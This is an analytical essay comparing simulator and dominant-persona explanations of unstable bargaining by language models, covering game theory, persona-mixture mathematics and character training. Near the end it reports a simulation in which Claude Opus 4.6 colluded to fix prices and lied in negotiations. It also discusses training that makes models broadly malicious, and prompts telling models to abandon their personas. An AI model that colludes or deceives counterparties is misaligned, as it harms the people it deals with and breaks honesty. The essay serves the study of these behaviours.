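# Simulator and persona accounts of unstable bargaining by language models

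## Bargaining games, language models and the instability to be explained

Language models now shop, negotiate and trade on people's behalf. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A developer turns it into an agent by letting its text trigger actions, such as making an offer or placing an order. To study how these agents bargain, researchers have mostly used games from experimental economics, because the payoffs are fixed and the choices are easy to count. The results have been hard to interpret because a model that cooperates under one description of a game may defect under another with the same payoffs, and the next version of the model may behave differently again. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a model has a bargaining disposition of its own or only a set of characters that different contexts bring out.

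### From base model to assistant

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of training in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters Θ to raise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), the log-probability the model gives to each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it. This produces a base model, which will continue a sermon, a quarrel over the price of a rug or a game theory exam. The training objective doesn't favor any of these voices over the others. In the second stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then tune it further toward answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning against a second model trained to predict those preferences. Van Duijn and colleagues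 note that fine-tuning also helps to establish a persona. For example, a company can make its customer service bot formal and empathetic, or casual and witty. Post-training reinforces a persona called the Assistant, which is the one chatbot users normally meet.

The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Two runs of the same prompt in an experiment can therefore end in different moves.

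### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two purely self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Human players nevertheless cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot versions, according to a meta-analysis cited by Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

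Repeating the game can change which choice is selfish, depending on how the game ends. If both players know that round ten is the last, the selfish choice in that round is to defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so defection is the selfish choice there too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Many experiments avoid this by making the end uncertain. The version in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has a 70% chance of another round after each one. If the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and defects forever after, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points, while defecting from the start earns 5 + 0.7 × 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 7.3. With these payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent is at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.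 A cooperative move in a repeated game may therefore be self-interested, even if the same move would look generous in a single round.

The other games are about dividing something. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 tokens. If the responder accepts, both players get their proposed shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept a single one, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. But human proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders do turn down offers they find unfair.

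In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously name the share of 100 they want. Each receives their demand if the two add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get zero. Theory gives little guidance on what to demand, because any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by changing their own demand alone. A demand of 60 may therefore reflect greed, or just a belief that the other player will demand 40.

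Price haggling is the closest of these games to real trade. The buyer will pay at most b and the seller will accept at least s, and usually neither knows the other's limit. In the notation of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a deal at price p is worth b − p to the buyer and p − s to the seller, and both get zero if there is no deal. The surplus is b − s, and the buyer's share of it is (b − p)/(b − s). *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) has a seller who will take no less than $225,000 and a buyer who will pay no more than $235,000. If they settle at $228,000, the buyer gains $7,000 of the $10,000 surplus, a share of 70%. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measures the split as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which is −$4,000 here and would be zero at the midpoint of $230,000.

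Because a final price does not show how the parties reached it, *LLM Rationalis?* also records how far an opening offer lies from the midpoint and the fraction of turns in which an agent concedes nothing. Such measures partly describe an agent's bargaining style, meaning its regular pattern of opening demands, concessions, acceptances, threats and honesty.

### Cooperating and claiming a share

Cooperation in a dilemma and modesty in a bargain are different acts rather than a single trait. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gives up a certain gain and makes the total larger. The players together earn 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Tough haggling reduces the total only if it prevents a deal. Caution also has opposite effects in the two games. A player who fears the worst outcome will defect in the dilemma, where defection guarantees at least 1, but will ask for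 little in the demand game, where a small claim is the safe one.

There is some evidence that language models' cooperation rates do not predict how aggressively they bargain. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that, when models bargained with each other, their average demands lay between 32% and 51% of the total regardless of their cooperation rates. Affonso concluded that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are independent. The data do not fully support this conclusion, because only 16 of the models played against each other, and the four Claude models with the highest cooperation rates, around 70%, were not among them. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection. Still, a cooperation rate is a poor substitute for observing how a model bargains,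 and much of the research on "bargaining" by language models reports only cooperation rates.

### An early example

The best-known demonstration that a story can override payoffs is *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), though the models it tested are now of historical interest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four one-shot games under five framings, with 300 runs of each combination. A framing is the story used to present a game. In one, the model was a chief executive about to meet the head of another firm; in another, it was choosing a code of conduct with a friend. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the cooperator 2. The model had to answer with a single letter.

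Lorè and Heydari published charts without counts, but *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the counts from those charts. By these estimates, GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 prisoner's dilemmas between chief executives and in about 296 of 300 between friends. LLaMa-2's count rose from about 10 to 274, and GPT-3.5's only from 26 to 97. The GPT-4 estimates fit Lorè and Heydari's own description of the model as playing almost entirely one way or the other and always cooperating with friends.

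GPT-3.5 looks the steadiest of the three, but it mostly defected even in a game where cooperating was better for each player individually. Part of its consistency therefore came from its choices not depending on the payoffs.

It is debatable whether the two stories describe the same game. The prompts, which Lorè and Heydari (2023) printed in full in the preprint, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, assign the same points to the same pairs of moves. But the points represent the firm's profit in the business story, and in the friends story they are a subjective score for what is best for the friendship and fits the player's values. A player whose stated aim is to preserve a friendship has a reason to cooperate beyond the points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count two framings as equivalent if the actions and payoffs match after relabeling, which these do. The two stories may well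 not be equivalent under a stricter standard that also considers what the points represent. Experiments with people have the same ambiguity, and people respond to such labels too. Lorè and Heydari cite work in which calling a game a Wall Street venture or a community endeavor changed how people played it.

### Four kinds of instability

Instability here means a change in behavior while the incentives stay fixed, which excludes much ordinary variation. For example, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tripled the profit margin that a buyer and a seller had to divide, and the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. Whether or not that shift was sensible, it doesn't count as instability, because the two sides faced a different bargain. The remaining variation falls into four categories.

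| Instability | What changes | What stays fixed | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across wordings | Story or phrasing | Model and payoffs | Difference in cooperation rate, or in average share, between two wordings |
| Across runs | The random draw | The whole prompt | Chance that two runs disagree, 2p(1 − p), where p is the cooperation rate |
| Across rounds | Stage of the game | Payoffs and the opponent's rule of play | Rate in a late round minus rate in an early one |
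| Across versions | The model | Prompts, payoffs and opponents | Difference in rate between the old version and the new |

To measure the effect of a wording change, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, use the absolute difference between the average outcomes before and after it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues prefer a score that compares whole distributions of moves for the two wordings that differ most, where 1 means identical play and 0 means complete reversal. GPT-4's play in the two prisoner's dilemmas scores about 0.05. Newer experiments show that changes much smaller than a new story can also alter play. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports that rephrasing and moving one sentence about the chance of another round raised cooperation from 0 of 40 to 37 of 40. A model can evidently be stable in one kind of game and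 fragile in another, since rewording changed GPT-4.1's cooperation by less than one percentage point on average in a separate set of 640 one-shot games.

An experimenter who runs each prompt only a few times can easily confuse variation across runs with variation across wordings. GPT-4 hardly varied within either story. It made the same choice in every run of the business prompt, and two runs of the friends prompt would have differed under 3% of the time. LLaMa-2 varied much more in the stag hunt, a game in which the best reply is to match the other player. Under the business story it cooperated in about 170 of 300 runs, so two runs would have differed nearly half the time. Either move can be reasonable in that game, and Lorè and Heydari suggest that mixing them may even be a sign of better strategic play.

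Instability across rounds is the hardest kind to measure fairly, because fewer rounds remain as a game of known length goes on. Affonso subtracted the cooperation rate in round nine from the rate in round ten, and found that Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from above 54% to zero. A selfish player that had cooperated for its reputation would do the same, so the drop is a response to incentives and does not count as instability in the strict sense. A constant 70% chance of continuing after each round gives a cleaner test, because the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. The opponent should also follow a fixed rule, such as copying the model's last move. Otherwise two models react to each other, and a small early difference can grow.

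Comparisons across versions need to account for model size. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation among OpenAI models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but Mini and Nano are different size tiers. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell about eightfold over three generations, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%.

### Two explanations and a third candidate

The simulator account starts from the base model, which is pretrained on text full of ruthless dealers, loyal friends and textbook game theorists. The model learns to continue text about all of them, and the context selects which one it enacts. In the formal version, behavior is a weighted mixture of characters, and the prompt shifts the weights. On this view, the two stories led GPT-4 to enact different characters, and it had no underlying bargaining disposition for them to distort.

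The dominant-persona account holds that post-training makes the Assistant prevail in most contexts. Character training, which aims at particular traits and values, then gives the Assistant a bargaining style that researchers can measure and developers can shape. On this account, bargaining should change between versions because each is trained differently, but rewording a prompt should matter little unless the new wording asks for another character.

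The third possible explanation is noise. Random sampling alone will make runs differ, and a model may also react to a stray word or repeat the pattern of earlier moves without playing a character. Sampling cannot explain the GPT-4 result, because the standard error of a cooperation rate over 300 runs is at most about 3 percentage points, and the gap was nearly 99 points. It is harder to choose between the other two explanations, because a model that had taken on the character of a friend would cooperate, and so would a single steady Assistant that had read its instructions and was trying to preserve the friendship.

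## The simulator account and its predictions for bargaining

The simulator account started as a description of base models, and its founding texts barely mention bargaining. They try to explain why a page of a base model's output often reads like the work of one person with one set of opinions, even though its pretraining data come from millions of people who disagree with each other. Their proposed explanation is that predicting the rest of a document well requires inferring what kind of person wrote the beginning.

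### Many authors in one model

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small language model on them. The model's own articles split in similar proportions: 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the output was A-type 89% of the time.

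Andreas concludes that we should expect beliefs in the individual authors such a model imitates, not in the model as a whole. A new sample starts with no particular author, and each word narrows down who could be speaking. By the same reasoning, there is no single amount the model demands until the context gives some hint of the speaker. As Andreas acknowledges, real models are messier than the toy model and sometimes contradict themselves within a document.

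The account takes its vocabulary from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Janus separates the simulator, which is the model run repeatedly to extend a text, from the simulacra, which are the characters and other things that appear in the text. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam. If the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics can't produce correct answers, since another student under the same laws may pass. Janus thinks people make this mistake about language models whenever they draw general conclusions from a model's response to one prompt. Concluding that "GPT-4 defects" from the chief-executive story alone would be an example.

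Janus also argued that a model trained only to predict can simulate characters with any goal, as competently as its predictive power allows. A better base model should therefore be able to simulate both more capable swindlers and more capable peacemakers. The improvement alone gives no reason to expect more of one than the other.

### Twenty questions and secret prices

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up janus's distinction and added a way to observe it. They first describe a chatbot as playing a role, then point out that this wrongly suggests an actor who studied the part beforehand. A language model instead has a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far. They call this distribution a superposition, and it narrows as the conversation goes on. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents any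 of these characters.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the simulator account with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only generates answers that fit its earlier ones. The user can check this by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the same answers, which couldn't happen if it had picked one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is undecided in the same way. They add that the chatbot can easily be made to stick to one object in the game by letting it write the object down where the user can't see it.

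Later experiments support both points. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four open-weight models host the word-guessing game. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. When the models could see only the public conversation, they confirmed the revealed word and no other in 2% to 12% of runs. When they could also see their own earlier private reasoning, they did so in 82% to 98%. Without that reasoning, a model's replies depend only on the public conversation, so they can't differ between two secrets that both fit it.

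Real models are often less consistent with their earlier answers than Shanahan describes. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games in which ChatGPT Voice scored guesses at a five-digit number it said it had chosen. By the seventh turn of every game, no possible number fit all the scores it had given.

Kocakir and Ugurdag list a private reservation price, the worst price a negotiator will accept, among the secrets that raise the same problem. A selling agent told to choose a minimum price and keep it to itself may have no minimum at all, unless its software provides a hidden place to write one, and the buyer could hardly tell. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations of a guessing game, an honest host's games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, and so did those of an ideal host who had no secret number but always gave answers that some number would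 fit. A host who exploited this freedom raised the average to 8.37. A seller without a fixed minimum could likewise always set it just above the latest offer. An experimenter can prevent this by stating the limit in the agent's instructions, but an instruction such as "Accept no less than $225,000" still leaves the seller's character open, including how hard it will haggle.

Honesty is also harder to measure if the model never chose a secret. *Lying to Win* (2026) copies a guessing game into parallel conversations and counts a model as deceptive if it denies every object that still fits its answers. But a model that never chose an object could also deny them all without intending to deceive. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked about each number in a separate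 conversation. The rates of "yes" across the ten numbers should add up to 1, but for 11 of the models they added up to less than 0.05. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answered "no" because any one guess is probably wrong.

Shanahan and colleagues offer a better test of lying. Suppose one buyer knows a used car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A dishonest dealer should lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the lie. If an agent mentions a rival offer and the amount changes every time the reply is regenerated in the same context, the agent is making up the offer as it goes. A false statement that stays the same across regenerations may come from wrong information in the model or from a character who is lying consistently.

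### A mixture of bargainers

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the account in mathematical form. They describe a base model's next utterance as an average over the possible states of the speaker, each weighted by how well it fits the context. With a finite list of personas k, this becomes:

P(action | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(action | k, context)

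The first factor is the weight on a persona, and the second is what that persona would do. A prompt can change behavior by changing either one. A story about friendship might make the speaker less likely to be a dealer, while a larger surplus might lead the same dealer to ask for more.

The variance of demands splits in a similar way. If persona k has weight wₖ, mean demand μₖ and variance σₖ², and the overall mean is μ, then:

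Variance of demands = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is variation within personas, such as one dealer asking for 78 today and 82 tomorrow. The second is variation between personas.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and the model can speak as a fair persona that always asks for 50 or a hard one that always asks for 80. All the variation in demands is then between personas. If the personas have equal weight, the mean demand is 65 and the variance is 0.5 × 15² + 0.5 × 15² = 225, so the standard deviation is 15. If the fair persona has 95% of the weight, the mean is 51.5 and the standard deviation is about 6.5.

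Suppose the second prompt also includes a cue, such as a sentence about crushing the competition, that is 19 times more likely in text about hard bargainers than in text about fair ones. The odds of the hard persona were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The cue multiplies them by 19, which makes them even, and a second independent cue of the same strength makes them 19 to 1. The table also shows the chance of a deal when two copies of the model play the Nash demand game with independently drawn personas. Their demands are compatible only if both are fair.

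| Cues in the prompt | Weight on the hard persona | Mean demand | Standard deviation | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 51.5 | 6.5 | 90% |
| One | 50% | 65 | 15 | 25% |
| Two | 95% | 78.5 | 6.5 | 0.25% |

A single sentence can thus take a model from nearly always reaching a deal to usually failing. Demands vary most in the middle row, where the cues leave it least clear who is speaking. The mean demand there is 65, but the model doesn't demand 65 in any run. If the model were a single bargainer who hardened gradually as the language got tougher, its demands would cluster around 65. A researcher who reports only the average can't tell these two cases apart.

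*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats whether a model has robust dispositions to act as a key question in deciding whether it has beliefs and desires. On the simulator account, a disposition to demand 80 belongs to a character. But the rule that turns contexts into weights on characters is a stable property of a given model version, so the model still has a disposition worth measuring, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Researchers can measure this rule by varying the context, but they can't expect one number that holds for every prompt.

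### Why a run should settle

Each move a model makes becomes part of the context for its next one. Its opening demand is therefore evidence about who is speaking, just as a sentence in the prompt is.

Suppose the personas are a little less rigid, so that the hard one opens at 80 with probability 0.9 and the fair one with probability 0.05. An opening of 80 is then 18 times likelier from the hard persona. If the model starts with even weights on the two, that opening raises the weight on the hard persona to about 95%, and any other opening lowers it to about 10%. In this case, 47.5% of runs would open at 80 and mostly continue as hard bargainers, while the rest would mostly continue as fair ones. Identical prompts would therefore lead to different kinds of negotiation, depending on a random draw at the start. A model that started at 95% fair would need two such openings to become about 94%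 hard, since the first would only bring it close to even.

Kang and colleagues describe the same forking in simulated people and don't regard it as an error by the model. A short description leaves most of a person's traits unspecified, so two runs from it may fill in conflicting ones. An experimenter who wants to keep talking to the same person has to copy the new traits into the context of later queries, because nothing else preserves them.

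Real models seem to update more slowly than Bayes' rule implies in this example. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that suited a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model's next answer was to suit it too. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, and γ and α are fitted to the data. Predictions from the full model, which also covers direct changes to the network's activations, correlated at 0.98 with results held back from the fitting. The log-odds rise less than proportionally with the number of examples. If the exponent 1 − α were one half, for instance, four hard demands would count only as much as two do in the simple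 calculation.

The models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, but they were post-trained, so this kind of updating can persist after assistant training. Whether it works the same way in a negotiation is less certain, because Bigelow and colleagues wrote the example answers into the context themselves, whereas a bargaining agent would react to its own moves and another party's.

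### What to look for in bargaining data

The account predicts that demands will vary across runs but be consistent within a run. If the persona stays fixed during a run and its demands vary independently around its mean, the correlation between two demands from the same run equals the between-persona term in the variance formula divided by the total variance. If both personas in the example have a standard deviation of 5 and are equally likely, this correlation is 225/250, or 0.9. Sampling noise alone would give a correlation of about zero.

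A model that just copies its previous move would also produce a high correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough. A better check is whether the opening demand predicts other kinds of behavior later in the run, since a persona is a bundle of traits. Runs that open at 80 should also contain more bluffs and threats and slower concessions. A scripted opponent also matters here because a user's messages can coax a chatbot into a new role, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.

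Some evidence counts against this kind of coherence. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) compares short surveys of agents built on nine open models with how the same agents behave in conversation. In aggregate, the agents look human, and pairs with more distant preferences agree less. But they drift toward agreement whatever their profile, and telling them to hold a firm stance made even opposed pairs agree slightly more. This looks more like one accommodating character underlying all the agents than a distinct character for each. However, each agent answered the survey in isolation. On the simulator account, an answer given in one conversation affects another only if it appears in that conversation's context, so the finding is strongest where the shared prompt had already specified the character.

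The simulator account also predicts that a change of wording will shift behavior only if it carries information about the speaker. Calling the other player a friend should therefore have a large effect, while changing the letters that stand for the two moves should have almost none. Researchers could estimate the strength of a cue before running the game by comparing the probability a base model assigns to the sentence in a passage about a hard bargainer with the probability it assigns in a passage about a fair one. The ratio would predict the size of the shift.

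Finally, base models should vary more than post-trained ones, because assistant training concentrates the weight on fewer characters. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, generating eight continuations of each conversation. On Reddit threads, the base models' continuations differed more from each other in wording and meaning. The post-trained models also had trouble staying in someone else's role. When they played a traveler with private preferences in a planning task, they mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 of those preferences per message on average, compared with about 0.9 for real people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. A negotiator who reveals that much loses considerable bargaining power.

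*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the closest evidence from bargaining itself. The researchers gave 120 pairs of base and post-trained models transcripts of bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated matrix games, and measured the probability each model assigned to each choice the human player could make next. Base models predicted the actual choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the bargaining game, they did better in 75 comparisons and worse in 4. Post-trained models did better in one-shot games and in the first round of the longer ones, before there was any history to react to.

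This fits the idea that base models use the earlier rounds to work out what sort of player they are continuing. Shapira and colleagues have another explanation, that post-training pulls predictions toward what people approve of, while real players retaliate and hold grudges. Both could be true. But the experiment measured how well models predict people, not how widely the models' own demands vary. Even finding less variation after post-training wouldn't settle the dispute, because the dominant-persona account also predicts it.

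### Can anything count against it?

The most serious objection to the simulator account is that it can fit any result. It can explain a demand of 50 as the model simulating a fair person, a demand of 80 as simulating a tough one, and a switch partway through as simulating a moody one. Janus's version is especially flexible because it allows characters that have no precedent in the training text and that can disappear when the scene changes.

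The formula doesn't help by itself, because it is a law of probability that holds for any system and any set of labels k. Even a coin toss can be written as a mixture of a persona that prefers heads and one that prefers tails. In the experiment where rewording one sentence about the chance of another round turned defection into cooperation, a defender of the simulator account could say that the first version sounded like a game theory exam and the second like a conversation between partners. The defender could have told a similar story just as easily if the result had gone the other way.

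The account makes testable predictions only if researchers fix its parts before they see the results. They would choose a short list of personas, measure how each one bargains under an explicit persona prompt, and estimate the strength of the cues on separate text. With the two rigid personas from the example, only one weight is then unknown, and the variance of the demands must equal (m − 50)(80 − m), where m is their mean. A mean of 65 therefore requires a standard deviation of 15. If the demands averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 3, this version of the account would be wrong, and a single bargainer with a middling demand would be a better description.

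The account would also be damaged, and more broadly, if play varied widely across runs and two moves from the same run agreed no more than moves from different runs. The same is true if arbitrary relabelings of the moves shifted play as much as strong cues about the speaker, or if opening demands did not help predict later threats and lies. In those cases, noise or sensitivity to stray words would explain the play as well as a character would.

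Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said that the effect of fine-tuning on their framework was unclear. Later versions extend the framework to assistants. One of these, the persona selection model, treats post-training as selecting and refining one of the available characters. Suppose that a cue moves a base model's demands from 50 to 80, while the post-trained version of the same model stays near 50 in every run. The simulator account could still be right about the base model, but it would explain little about the agents that people send to bargain for them.

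## The dominant-persona account and how character training works

The fullest version of the dominant-persona account is a theory of how training gives a chatbot its character, set out in *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from the same picture of base models as Andreas, janus and Shanahan, whom they credit. In their view, post-training takes one character that the base model can already simulate, the Assistant, and refines it until users rarely encounter any other.

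### How training refines one character

A base model learns its characters from pretraining text. In a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write, David gives Linda, a former colleague, a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job.

The same base model can serve as a crude assistant. A developer formats the text as a conversation between a user and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines much as it would write David's. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to make those lines more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think post-training makes the Assistant's personality and goals more definite, but that the Assistant remains a character the model simulates.

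Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a developer might train a model on a transcript in which the Assistant, selling a used car, invents a rival bid. If an unscrupulous character would do this half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, the unscrupulous character is 50 times as likely to produce the transcript. If the odds that the Assistant is unscrupulous started at 1 to 99, they are now 50 to 99, a probability of about one third. The effect should reach well beyond used cars, since unscrupulous characters also cheat at other things. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why models trained to write insecure code can turn malicious in unrelated conversations.

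If the user in the same transcript had asked for a bluff as a negotiation exercise, an honest character might comply 90% of the time and an unscrupulous one 95%, so the bluff would hardly change the odds between the two characters. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting, where training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behavior. When the prompts request the vulnerabilities in insecure code, training on that code no longer makes the model broadly malicious.

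The theory also affects how models should be trained to keep secrets. Marks and colleagues warn against training a model to protect confidential instructions by claiming not to know them, because a character who says that is a liar. Training it to say that it can't reveal them doesn't imply a dishonest character. By the same logic, a selling agent should learn to say "I won't tell you my minimum" rather than "I don't have one".

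These calculations only sketch what training does. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning is just updating on evidence about the speaker. Also, many otherwise decent people bluff when they haggle, so an invented bid might be much weaker evidence of bad character than a ratio of 50 to 1 suggests. Unless researchers estimate the ratio beforehand, this theory is as hard to refute as the simulator account.

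The two accounts differ only in the weights they assign in the mixture formula. The dominant-persona account assigns most of the weight to the Assistant whenever a user addresses a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to count minds in language models, accordingly calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" rather than one fleeting role among many.

### Writing a character and training it in

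Character training starts from a written description of the intended character. Anthropic published its current description for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude and mostly favors explaining values over laying down rules. It gives a reason that resembles the persona selection model, which is that training on even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. For example, a model that learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, might generalize to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first.

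Several passages in the document bear on bargaining. It asks Claude almost never to lie to or deliberately mislead the people it deals with, although it may withhold information. Askell and colleagues argue for this partly on the grounds of repeated play, since Claude talks to so many people that a lie that looks harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. They also distinguish Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should still consider. A Claude agent selling a house could therefore refuse to state its minimum price but could not state a false one, and it should give the buyer's interests some weight. These passages don't determine how high to open or how fast to concede, so those parts of Claude's bargaining style would have to come from broader traits or other training.

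Anthropic has released few details of how it trains on the document. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* asks the company for an overview of the method and for data on how the new text changed Claude's behavior. The best public account of such a procedure is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which gave 11 personas to each of three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, remorseful, sycophantic, loving and deliberately harmful assistants.

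Their procedure has three stages. They first write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

Next comes preference training. A larger teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing it. Training then favors the teacher's answer c over the model's own answer r by reducing this loss:

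−log σ( β [ log(π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)) ] )

x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the in-character answer becomes more likely relative to the model's old answer than it was under π₀. The constitution never appears in the model's prompt, so the model has to learn to behave in character by default.

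In the last stage, the model produces its own training data. It answers ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, for instance by writing a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to fill in details of the character that the constitution left out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

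In one test of how deeply training had changed the models, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. A second model then guessed the choice from the response. They repeated this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' rankings much more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

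The researchers also tested whether the models would drop their characters when told to. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as a request to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to the model's "real identity". A classifier then predicted the persona from the response. Models that had received their character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Characters produced by directly altering the network's activations held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters held up best on average. The trained models may have been following the instruction rather than resisting it, since a model whose default character is now sarcastic obeys a request to be itself by being sarcastic.

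In the third test, the original model answered a prompt and a trained model then responded to "Tell me more", so the conversation already contained a sample of the old character. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
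| Preference training and self-reflection data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This evidence supports the claim that developers can make lasting changes to a model's default character, but it is weaker evidence that they can shape how the model bargains. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing manner more than content. In their opening example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all refuse, each in its own voice. A classifier can therefore recognize sarcasm even if the model's decisions haven't changed. The models were also small, and none of the tests involved bargaining.

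### Whether the Assistant explains everything

Even a perfect description of the Assistant might not predict everything an agent does. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. This is hard to reconcile with a constitution that all but forbids lying. They ask whether such behavior comes from the Assistant or from something outside it, and describe a range of possible answers.

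On the operating-system view, the language model is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person living inside the simulation. Only the Assistant has goals, so the Assistant was lying when Opus 4.6 lied, perhaps because it took the order to maximize profit as permission to lie. This view is the most convenient for measuring bargaining style. If researchers understood the Assistant's character well enough, they could predict when it would lie again, and a developer could prevent those lies with better character training.

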